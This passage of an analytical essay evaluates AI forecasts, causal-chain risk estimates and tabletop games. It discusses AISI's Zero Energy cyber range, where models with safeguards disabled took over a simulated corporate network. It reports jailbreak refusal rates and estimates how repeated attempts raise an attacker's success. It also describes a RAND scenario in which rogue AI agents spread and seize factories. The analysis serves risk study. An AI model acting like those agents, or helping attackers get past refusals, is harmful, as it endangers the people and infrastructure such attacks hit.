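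The website AI Digest collected volunteers' numerical forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed the results. The forecasters made errors similar to those in *AI 2027*. They expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The errors in *AI 2027* on these two measures therefore probably reflect what informed people believed in early 2025, and have little to do with its story format.

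Other forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared several groups over 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

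*AI 2027* has one of the better records among dated AI scenarios, partly because it described unusually fast progress and progress turned out to be fast. If AI had stalled in 2025, the scenario would now look foolish next to a more cautious forecast.

### Effects on society

There is less evidence on predictions about society, because most of the numbers the team graded in February concerned computing power, test scores or money. Apart from revenue, the few social and political predictions with clear results did badly. China did not reorganise its AI industry as predicted, and the chosen survey found no rise in public concern.

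Forecasters seem to have done better on the economy. Todd notes that most of them, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. But "not much will change" is usually a safe forecast over 18 months. Forecasters also badly underestimated AI progress. Those who expected modest progress and small effects must therefore have overestimated how much a given amount of progress would affect the economy, and the two errors cancelled out. They may not cancel out again, since the effects could just be delayed.

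*AI 2027* contains social predictions that people could score. In its scenario for late 2026, junior programmers struggle to find work and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. "Struggle" is vague, but the protesters would be easy enough to count. In the scenario for July 2027, 10 percent of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend. A polling company could start asking about this now and have several results by then.

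## Which steps of a scenario can be tested by experiment?

A scenario in which AI does harm usually depends on several steps happening in turn, and researchers can test some of them now. Deliberate harm might involve five steps: an AI system can do the damage, someone with a motive has access to it, that person uses it to cause harm, the defences fail, and the harm spreads beyond the first victim.

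### Multiplying the steps

The probability of the harm is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(access | capability) × P(use | capability, access) × P(defences fail | all of these) × P(spread | all of these)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a planner wants to estimate the chance that, within a year, an attacker uses AI to break into a particular company and the damage spreads to its customers. If we use invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, their product is 0.0027, or 0.27 percent.

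Halving any one of these numbers halves the answer, so the step that matters most is the one whose probability the planner is least sure of. The table varies the probability of one step at a time over an invented range and keeps the other four at their best guesses.

| Step | Best guess | Range | Chance of harm across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.24 to 0.30 percent |
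| Access | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.11 to 0.43 percent |
| Use | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 1.08 percent |
| Defences fail | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.09 to 0.54 percent |
| Spread | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.14 to 0.54 percent |

In this example, uncertainty about use changes the answer twentyfold, while uncertainty about capability hardly changes it. Without test results, a planner might have put capability anywhere between 0.1 and 1, which would change the answer tenfold. A good experiment is useful because it narrows that kind of range, but after that, more tests of the same step add little.

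The probability of each step also has to be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. If an earlier step gives an attacker a very capable AI system, the next step should use the rate at which the company's defences fail against that attacker. If that rate is 0.3 but the estimate uses a rate of 0.1 from ordinary attacks, the calculated risk will be a third of its true value.

### A cyberattack on a company

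Researchers test the first step with capability evaluations, in which they give an AI system a task and see whether it succeeds. They long tested hacking with puzzles written for human competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles are too simple and rarely include anyone watching for intruders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore builds simulated company networks based on the ways it thinks AI could do harm.

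On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Nobody deliberately left a way in. Each AI system had to gain control of the research department's computers without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

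Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on one network. If its true success rate on that network were only 78 percent, it would have had about a 5 percent chance of doing that (0.78¹²), so the true rate is probably higher. The runs are much weaker evidence about its success rate on other networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested on real software and hardware, solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the hardest.

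Zero Energy still shows that good security design alone does not keep the best models out, which was an open question in the spring. In April, when an AI system first completed AISI's earlier test, AISI concluded only that it could attack small and weakly defended networks. In May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI said its evidence did not show how AI would perform against defended company systems.

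AISI's test doesn't show what would happen if people tried to stop the attack. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team to respond to the intrusion. One standard protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. All of this made the task easier. Other differences from real companies could make the test easier or harder than a real attack. Most companies rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked, but they also have careless users and forgotten old systems, which could give an attacker more openings.

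AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions that the public uses, as it notes in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This was sensible for testing capability, because a refusal would have hidden what the models could do. But somebody has to test separately whether the public can get access to those capabilities.

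OpenAI tested its models with a set of attempts to trick them into helping with attacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker's probability of access may be higher than the remaining 8.5 percent, because the attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59 percent. The probability may also be lower, because a long attack needs many helpful answers and OpenAI may close the account after the first few suspicious requests. An attacker can also avoid the company's safeguards altogether by using a downloadable model, once one is good enough.

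Experiments can't show whether criminals will use AI in attacks, but security agencies can watch for it. Software makers issued security updates at record rates over the summer, but attacks had not risen similarly by 22 September, when Martin wrote *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Two months later, the National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

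Governments test defences by staging attacks on organisations that have agreed to them. In August the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, described two such exercises, which Geller compares in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026). One organisation provided government services and the other ran a water system, and CISA used the same approach on both. Staff at one cut off infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). The testers still reached the most sensitive systems at both. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often defences fail, and the attackers were people, not AI models. But the exercises show that a fast response doesn't always keep an intruder out, so adding a security team to Zero Energy might not have stopped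 the models.

Estimates of the last step have to come from past attacks, because no one can responsibly let an attack spread through real companies to see how far it goes.

### Programmers' jobs

Causal chains can also describe harms that nobody intends. In one scenario, AI helps programmers write code faster, the extra code becomes finished software, employers can then get the software they want from fewer people, and they cut jobs instead of making more software. Each step has a size as well as a probability, and the effect can shrink from one step to the next.

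*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this shrinkage among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with others who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three kinds of tool: software that completes a line as they type, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

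| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

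They explain the shrinkage by weak links. People still have to review code, decide what to release and launch it, and more code is of limited use if they can't keep up. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, then automating a share *s* of the work completely can multiply output by at most

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

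Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. Suppose, for illustration, that AI took over half of the work at one stage. Even an unlimited supply of free code would then multiply output by no more than 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, which is a gain of about 26 percent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found the same bottleneck inside one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The number of reviewers grew more slowly, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19 to 84 percent.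 Developers undid changes no more often than before.

AI probably did not cause all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI caused a rise of 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave 14 and 18 percent. Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice. The company paid for unlimited AI use, so the results were probably better than they would be at most firms.

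Neither study measured jobs, but an estimate of job losses depends heavily on which step's figure it uses. If AI multiplies a programmer's output by 2.8 and employers want no more software than before, they need 64 percent fewer programmers (1 − 1/2.8). If it multiplies output by 1.3, they need 23 percent fewer, or as many as before if cheaper software leads customers to buy 30 percent more of it. These calculations are only illustrative, partly because the gains in the GitHub data were larger for less active developers and don't translate directly into a whole firm's output. Still, a scenario writer who calculated job losses directly from the coding figure would skip the steps where most of the effect disappears.

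If AI systems become good enough to review code reliably, human review will delay releases less, and releases may catch up with commits. The GitHub data end in March 2026, and AI has advanced a good deal since then.

### Trials with people and tests in the field

Developers in both of those studies chose when to adopt AI, so something else could explain part of their gains. A controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning AI access at random. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers given an early AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from 6 to 46 percent. In METR's trial, AI slowed experienced open-source developers down by 19 percent.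 As with AI tutors, the result of one trial in one setting is a poor guide to other settings.

Researchers can use the same design to study misuse by giving two similar groups a safe stand-in for a harmful task, letting only one group use AI, and comparing the results. AISI made no such comparison in the Zero Energy test. It measured what the models could do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker, who might steer them past the points where the models get stuck.

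A trial of this kind tests a task that researchers have chosen, while a field test examines what people do with a system under conditions closer to ordinary use. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA, which tests the same application in three ways. Testers first check whether it does what its developer claims, then try to make it misbehave, and finally let ordinary people use it and study what happens. One task in the pilot was to build a chatbot that could discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a harmless stand-in for a system that has to protect confidential information.

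Combining these tests is useful because each kind can find problems that the others miss. A chatbot might reveal a secret when an expert presses it but never to ordinary users, or it might pass every prepared test and then mislead people who phrase their questions badly. However, field tests are slower and more expensive, and volunteers who know they are in a study may be more careful than they would be at home. A session also can't show the effects of using a chatbot for years.

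### Methods from aviation, finance and nuclear power

Other industries have analysed chains of failures for decades. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews more than 100 techniques, mainly from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selects ten that AI companies could use to assess catastrophic risks.

Three techniques help people find risks. In scenario analysis, they start from possible developments and work out what dangers could follow. In the fishbone method, they start from an accident, repeatedly ask why it might happen, and sort the causes into categories such as equipment, people and management. Typologies and taxonomies organise known risks so that gaps are easier to see.

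Another five techniques help people understand a risk once they have found it. Besides the Delphi method and cross-impact analysis, these are causal maps, bow ties and system-theoretic process analysis. A causal map shows how events influence each other. A bow tie is a diagram with the accident in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts mark the safeguards on each side, so they can easily see a cause that nothing blocks. They use system-theoretic process analysis to examine how the controls themselves could not work as intended. The last two techniques, checklists and risk matrices, help a company decide whether a risk is acceptable. A risk matrix ranks risks by likelihood and severity.

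Koessler and Schuett most strongly recommend taxonomies, the Delphi method and risk matrices, and advise companies to combine several techniques. They also say that these techniques won't be enough for catastrophic risks, and that companies need to test their models for dangerous capabilities as well. Their review is a good guide to what each technique can do, but it doesn't show that AI companies that use them have fewer accidents. They concede that there is little evidence that the scenarios produced by scenario analysis come true.

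### Putting numbers on cyber risk

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tried to quantify the risk from such chains in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack and divided each attack into steps. For each model, SaferAI estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Multiplying these four quantities gives the expected damage.

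Effects can grow along this kind of chain as well as shrink. If AI increased each of the four factors by 30 percent (an invented figure), the damage would almost triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9), but someone who looked at only one factor would see a modest change.

To connect the models with real tests, SaferAI asked experts how an AI system with a given score on hacking benchmarks would affect each factor. It used the Delphi method with human experts and also had language models stand in for experts. Each estimate was a range, so SaferAI combined them by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the estimated ranges create in the final figure.

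The approach makes every assumption visible, and a planner can change one number and see how the result changes. But the link between a benchmark score and real attacks is still a matter of judgement. Benchmarks also stop being useful here once the best models solve nearly every task, because two systems with the same top score may differ greatly in ability.

### Feedback, missing paths and guesses

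A causal chain runs in one direction, so it leaves out feedback from people's reactions. For example, more attacks lead companies to spend more on defence, which makes later attacks less likely to succeed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the flood of pull requests led managers to automate reviews, which allowed the flood to continue. Koessler and Schuett warn that the fishbone method misses such loops, and they think fault trees and event trees, two older ways of drawing chains, are too simple on their own for the same reason. Analysts can add loops with a causal map or recalculate the chain every few months with new numbers, but neither would help much if the whole chain of events took only days.

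A more serious problem is that a chain covers only the path that somebody thought of. Suppose the company in the earlier example faces ten other paths to the same harm, each with a probability of 0.2 percent. If the paths are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9973 × 0.998¹⁰, or about 2.2 percent, more than eight times the original answer. The correct probability for one path is therefore only a minimum for the total probability of the harm.

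In this autumn's rise in attacks, AI made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The National Cyber Security Centre said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker would lack. The harm did not require the capability that AISI tested with Zero Energy. A planner might reasonably have begun the chain with "AI can break into a well-protected network without help", but one who waited for that step would have missed the harm.

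Experiments can test only some of the steps, so the probabilities of the others have to be guessed. If five guessed probabilities are each too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of 32. Independent errors would partly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about fivefold, but experts who read the same reports tend to be wrong in the same direction. A result such as 0.27 percent is therefore far less exact than it looks.

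These are good reasons to check the product against other evidence, such as how often similar companies suffer attacks, before treating it as a forecast. Writing the chain down can still be useful because it shows where people disagree. People who think the risk is large may agree about capability with people who think it is small, and disagree only about whether criminals will bother to try. Another capability test would not settle that disagreement. Experts can also check their guesses by recording them before a test. AISI could ask a group of experts to estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra would get into Zero Energy with a security team on duty, and then run the test.

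## What can be learned by playing a scenario out?

A causal chain leaves out how people would respond to each step, and tests of AI systems can't show this either. Tabletop games are one way to explore those responses. Players act as governments, companies or other actors and respond to a scenario as it unfolds. Armed forces have long used such games to train officers, and researchers have been developing them for AI since at least 2018.

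### A crisis in two hours

RAND, where Herman Kahn wrote his early scenarios, runs a series of AI games called Infinite Potential. In a report of the same name, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times with different players. A game takes two hours, needs at least ten people and requires no preparation.

The players play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each represents the interests of a department but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

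In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. The players can ask questions, but the briefing doesn't reveal who is responsible. They discuss what they want to achieve, compare options and advise the president.

The second turn takes place a week later in the story. The players learn from a new briefing that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking control of factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals. The players advise the president again, and then the facilitator asks them to look back at their first recommendations. Some groups in the series also discuss what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the discussions, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from different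 runs.

### Gaps in the plans

In all four games, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both at once, so some players looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

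The players also found that they didn't know which robots and vehicles were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only those. Any shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that owned the machines, and most of the people who understood the AI worked for companies too. The players concluded that the country had no plan for such an attack.

One game is enough to reveal a gap like this, but someone still has to check that it is real, because an agency could have a plan that none of the players had heard of. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

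Games can also show where it is unclear who has the authority to make a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, though definitions vary. Players first learn that China is spending $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who thought the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A real government could decide in advance who may approve bypassing them.

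The game was much less useful for deciding how to respond. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or slowing down China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Both groups had heard the same briefings, so they probably disagreed because of what they already believed.

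Each of these reports ends with lists of things the government should have. For a scenario called Viral Uplift, the list in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) includes better biological surveillance, early warning systems and more intelligence work. Such lists are a reasonable place to start, but the players don't have to pay for what they ask for, so a planner would still have to decide which items are worth their cost.

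### Forty-three races to powerful AI

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams make choices for the US and Chinese governments, and two for technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams compete to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

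Each turn represents two years. Each team describes two policy actions in its own words and decides how to divide its AI research. The US team's actions might include offering more visas to AI researchers, for example. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing, and can keep their research or policy actions secret even afterwards. The facilitator, who acts as umpire, then considers all the choices together and works out the results.

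For research, the facilitator follows a "technology tree", a chart that shows which advances a team needs before it can attempt the next. Policy actions take more judgement. The facilitator decides whether they work using each team's scores for budget and for diplomatic, military and cyber power, often with a roll of the dice. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, it may also have to pass a check that represents opposition in Congress. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, dice usually help decide whether the AI is safe.

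Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified 12 groups of recurring patterns in the games. Spying was common, and most teams broke rules in private while criticising others for it in public. Companies urged governments to take AI safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the more recent games, the supply of AI chips was China's main reason for acting against Taiwan.

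No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players already knew about AI risk and had argued for safety earlier in the game. However, teams often made this decision on the last turn, so they didn't have to live with the consequences as a real company would.

### What the designers put in

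Some of the patterns follow quite closely from the rules.

| What recurred | Rule that makes it more likely |
|---|---|
| Governments reacted late to problems caused by AI | Companies' research creates new problems unless governments act early, and a team has only two policy actions every two years |
| Teams said one thing and did another | Teams can keep their actions secret |
| Somebody usually broke an agreement to slow down | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply |
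| US elections disrupted long-term policy | Dice help decide an election every second turn |

The designers based these rules on how they think the world works, and they may be right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out, for example, that regulators were slow to deal with cars and social media. But if a rule makes governments slow, their slowness in 43 games adds no evidence that real governments will be slow.

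The finding that there is "usually at least one defection" from an agreement is also compatible with parties that mostly keep their word. If four parties sign an agreement and each independently has an 84 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all four do is 0.84⁴, or just under 50 percent. At least one party will therefore break it slightly more often than not.

Other patterns are harder to explain by the rules. The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns together at one table, though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. This shows what the players believed about China, but it is weaker evidence about China itself. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China. Most of the groups came through word of mouth, so many of the players were from circles already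 interested in AI risk. The five largest events were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often especially concerned about AI risk.

The choice of players could also explain why agreements tended to collapse, and games often ended badly, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that even US citizens struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways. The result may therefore depend largely on what these players imagined a Republican president would do.

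The three people who facilitated the games had also helped design them and later co-wrote the paper. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game describing what had happened, but did so for only 17 of the 43. For the paper, each facilitator separately listed the lessons they remembered, using their own forms as a reminder. A fourth author, who had not run any games, then led a session to group the lessons. Working separately at first was sensible, but the facilitators had been exchanging experiences for years, so their lists were not independent. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

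They also report that running the game has made them much more worried about a war over AI. That may be reasonable, but they wrote the rules and judged the outcomes, so they were partly reacting to their own assumptions.

### Lost jobs and the government's tools

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026), the newest report in RAND's series, is about the economy. Published in November, it combines notes from 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", in which advanced AI severely disrupts the economy. The players came from government, business and civil society, a broader group than the national security officials and analysts in Robot Insurgency.

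In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put entire categories of workers out of a job very quickly. RAND concluded that this could overwhelm safety nets and outpace every tool the government has. The players also discussed what the country would need if the economy, people's control of the technology and the legitimacy of institutions all broke down in the same period. A loss of legitimacy would make the other two problems harder to handle, because a government that people no longer accept would find it hard to raise taxes for the unemployed or order companies to switch off their systems.

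The agreement between so many groups is useful evidence of what worries informed people. It is much weaker evidence that AI will cause such a crisis, because the designers put the crisis into both scenarios. However many games people play, the share in which something happens doesn't measure how likely it is in reality. Robot Insurgency likewise has rogue AI agents in all four of its games.

The conclusion about the government's tools also depends on how quickly jobs disappear. Experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to shrink the labour force by 2050. If the decline took more than twenty years, existing programmes would have far more time to adapt. Governments also create new tools in a crisis, as the US Congress did with its emergency payments in spring 2020. An economist could test the players' warning by comparing the number of new claims the unemployment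 system could handle each month with different rates of job loss.

### Comparison groups and artificial players

Neither Intelligence Rising nor the RAND games had a control group of similar people who spent the same time reading about the scenario or discussing it without roles, so it isn't clear how many of the gaps people would have found in a simple meeting. The teams behind both series also changed details between games, which makes the runs harder to compare.

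Games can have comparison groups, though. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The American side has a new AI weapon, which misfires in the second move and causes casualties among Chinese militia crews. The researchers randomly varied whether they told a team that the weapon was accurate and its crew well trained, and whether China then tried to escalate the crisis or keep things as they were.

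China's behaviour affected what the teams did, but the researchers found no effect from the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. Officials might still respond to such information, because the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. With about 24 teams in each group, an action that half the teams would normally choose has to become roughly 28 percentage points more or less common before the change can be distinguished from chance. Detecting smaller effects would take hundreds of experts.

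Language models could play many more games cheaply, so Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis to three of OpenAI's models, asking each to simulate whole teams of experts. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. The newer GPT-4 matched the teams on only 10, and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more inclined than the teams to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) overstates the results when it summarises the study as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than people, since Lamparth and colleagues found no clear pattern in the second move.

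The simulated discussions were a bigger problem. The models' imaginary experts agreed with each other in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. A planner would learn little from such a game about how a divided cabinet would react.

These models are now old, and newer ones may simulate arguments better, but two problems could remain. The outcome of a game could depend on which company's model plays it. *AI Arms and Influence* tested newer models in imaginary nuclear crises and found tendencies similar to those in an earlier study of simpler games. In that study, Google's model played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models cooperatively and Anthropic's flexibly. Models may also be too similar to one another. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in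 Humans and Language Models* (2026) found that people's answers about how they make decisions varied more than models' answers did. A thousand games between similar players could all miss an unusual reaction that a planner needs to know about. Models seem better suited to testing a game's rules before people play it.

### Rehearsing for "the day after"

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately preparing for a catastrophe caused by AI and the public anger that would follow. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as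 inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

Lawson (2026) responded in *The Day After 2* that cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years. Somebody imagines a disaster, journalists report that serious people are worried, and their worry becomes evidence that the disaster is coming. The phrase "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war. RAND turned it into a planning method in the early 1990s, and Infinite Potential uses a version of that method today. In the scenario of a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its neighbours. Lawson points out that in the present war, cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

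One scenario that didn't happen as described is weak evidence against the method, since a scenario is not a forecast. Lawson's main point is much stronger. A careful company would rehearse for a disaster whether it thought the chance was 5 percent or 50 percent, so outsiders learn very little about the odds from the fact that it rehearses. Tests such as AISI's and real attacks are better evidence. Curi mentions an attack on South Korean financial firms in which a single hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers.

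Defenders of rehearsal can accept all of this, because they don't claim to show that a disaster is likely. Rich Girven, who works on RAND's games, writes that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that AGI is too uncertain for governments to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance, so much of the policy will probably be made during crises. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives examples of events that overturned presidents' plans, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Rehearsing also takes little time for what it can reveal. A two-hour game with twelve players takes 24 working hours in total, and it can reveal, for example, that nobody knows how to shut down a city's robots.

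Lawson agrees that planning for emergencies matters and that not all such exercises are ghost stories, but objects to companies using them as marketing aimed at members of Congress. Curi's reporting partly supports this. It describes executives who expect no regulation now but want to influence the laws that would follow a catastrophe, and whose planning focuses mainly on educating Congress. This resembles lobbying more than emergency preparation. A company that wanted to limit the damage from a cyberattack would also need to practise with the banks and power companies it expects the attack to hit.

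## Do scenarios improve people's judgement?

RAND's games had no control groups, and much of the research on how scenarios affect people's judgement has none either. Several experiments exist, but the participants were mostly students, managers and political experts, and none of them was making judgements about AI.

Scenarios might improve judgement by making people less overconfident. When managers are 90 percent sure that next year's profit margin will fall within a certain range, they should be right nine times in ten, but most people's ranges are too narrow for that. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios widen these ranges. MBA students gave ranges for quantities that mattered to a strategic issue of their choice, such as market share, and their ranges were wider after they had worked with scenarios. The study had no control group, so the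 students might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question for longer.

In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek did use a control group and found the opposite. They had psychology undergraduates forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who read scenarios were more confident than those who read none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the MBA students may have known more about what they were forecasting. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident.

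Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" sounds better than one that "loses 400 of 600". In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just finished an elaborate exercise may feel they decided well even if they didn't.

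### Transport planners and their scenarios

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops at American transport agencies, where experts, including company executives and government planners, advised on real investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year planning horizon. Each expert first said whether the agency should make an investment and how sure they were. The experts then split into groups and spent part of the day on one scenario per group, before meeting to compare the results across all three or four scenarios.

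Experts at a state transport department changed 55 percent of their judgements between the start and end of a scenario exercise, and experts at a port changed about 70 percent. But their average confidence hardly changed, going from 81.1 to 81.4 percent at the port.

Halfway through, when each expert had studied only one scenario, the experts at the port had moved towards investments that suited that scenario. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in it, they became more favourable 63 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for an investment that was wasteful in it. Some of this agreement was built into the study, because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful. Still, someone who has read *AI 2027* and no other scenario is in much the same position as these experts before they met the other groups.

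In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. They recommended committing to specific projects 65 percent of the time at first and 50 percent of the time after seeing several scenarios, when they more often chose options that left room to adapt. Scenario planners hope for this kind of shift, but these workshops had no control group either, and a day's discussion with other experts might have had the same effect. Phadnis and colleagues also analysed the 351 recommendations as if they were independent, though each person made 13 of them, so the result is less certain than their statistics imply.

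A later experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who analysed several scenarios were better at switching, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. This is more convincing than asking people to rate their own decisions, because the game had a right answer. But people can bring their biases into the scenarios they write. In the studies reported in *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning*, researchers showed managers, executives and postgraduates real but one-sided views of the business world, which greatly changed the scenarios they produced.

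### When every future seems likelier

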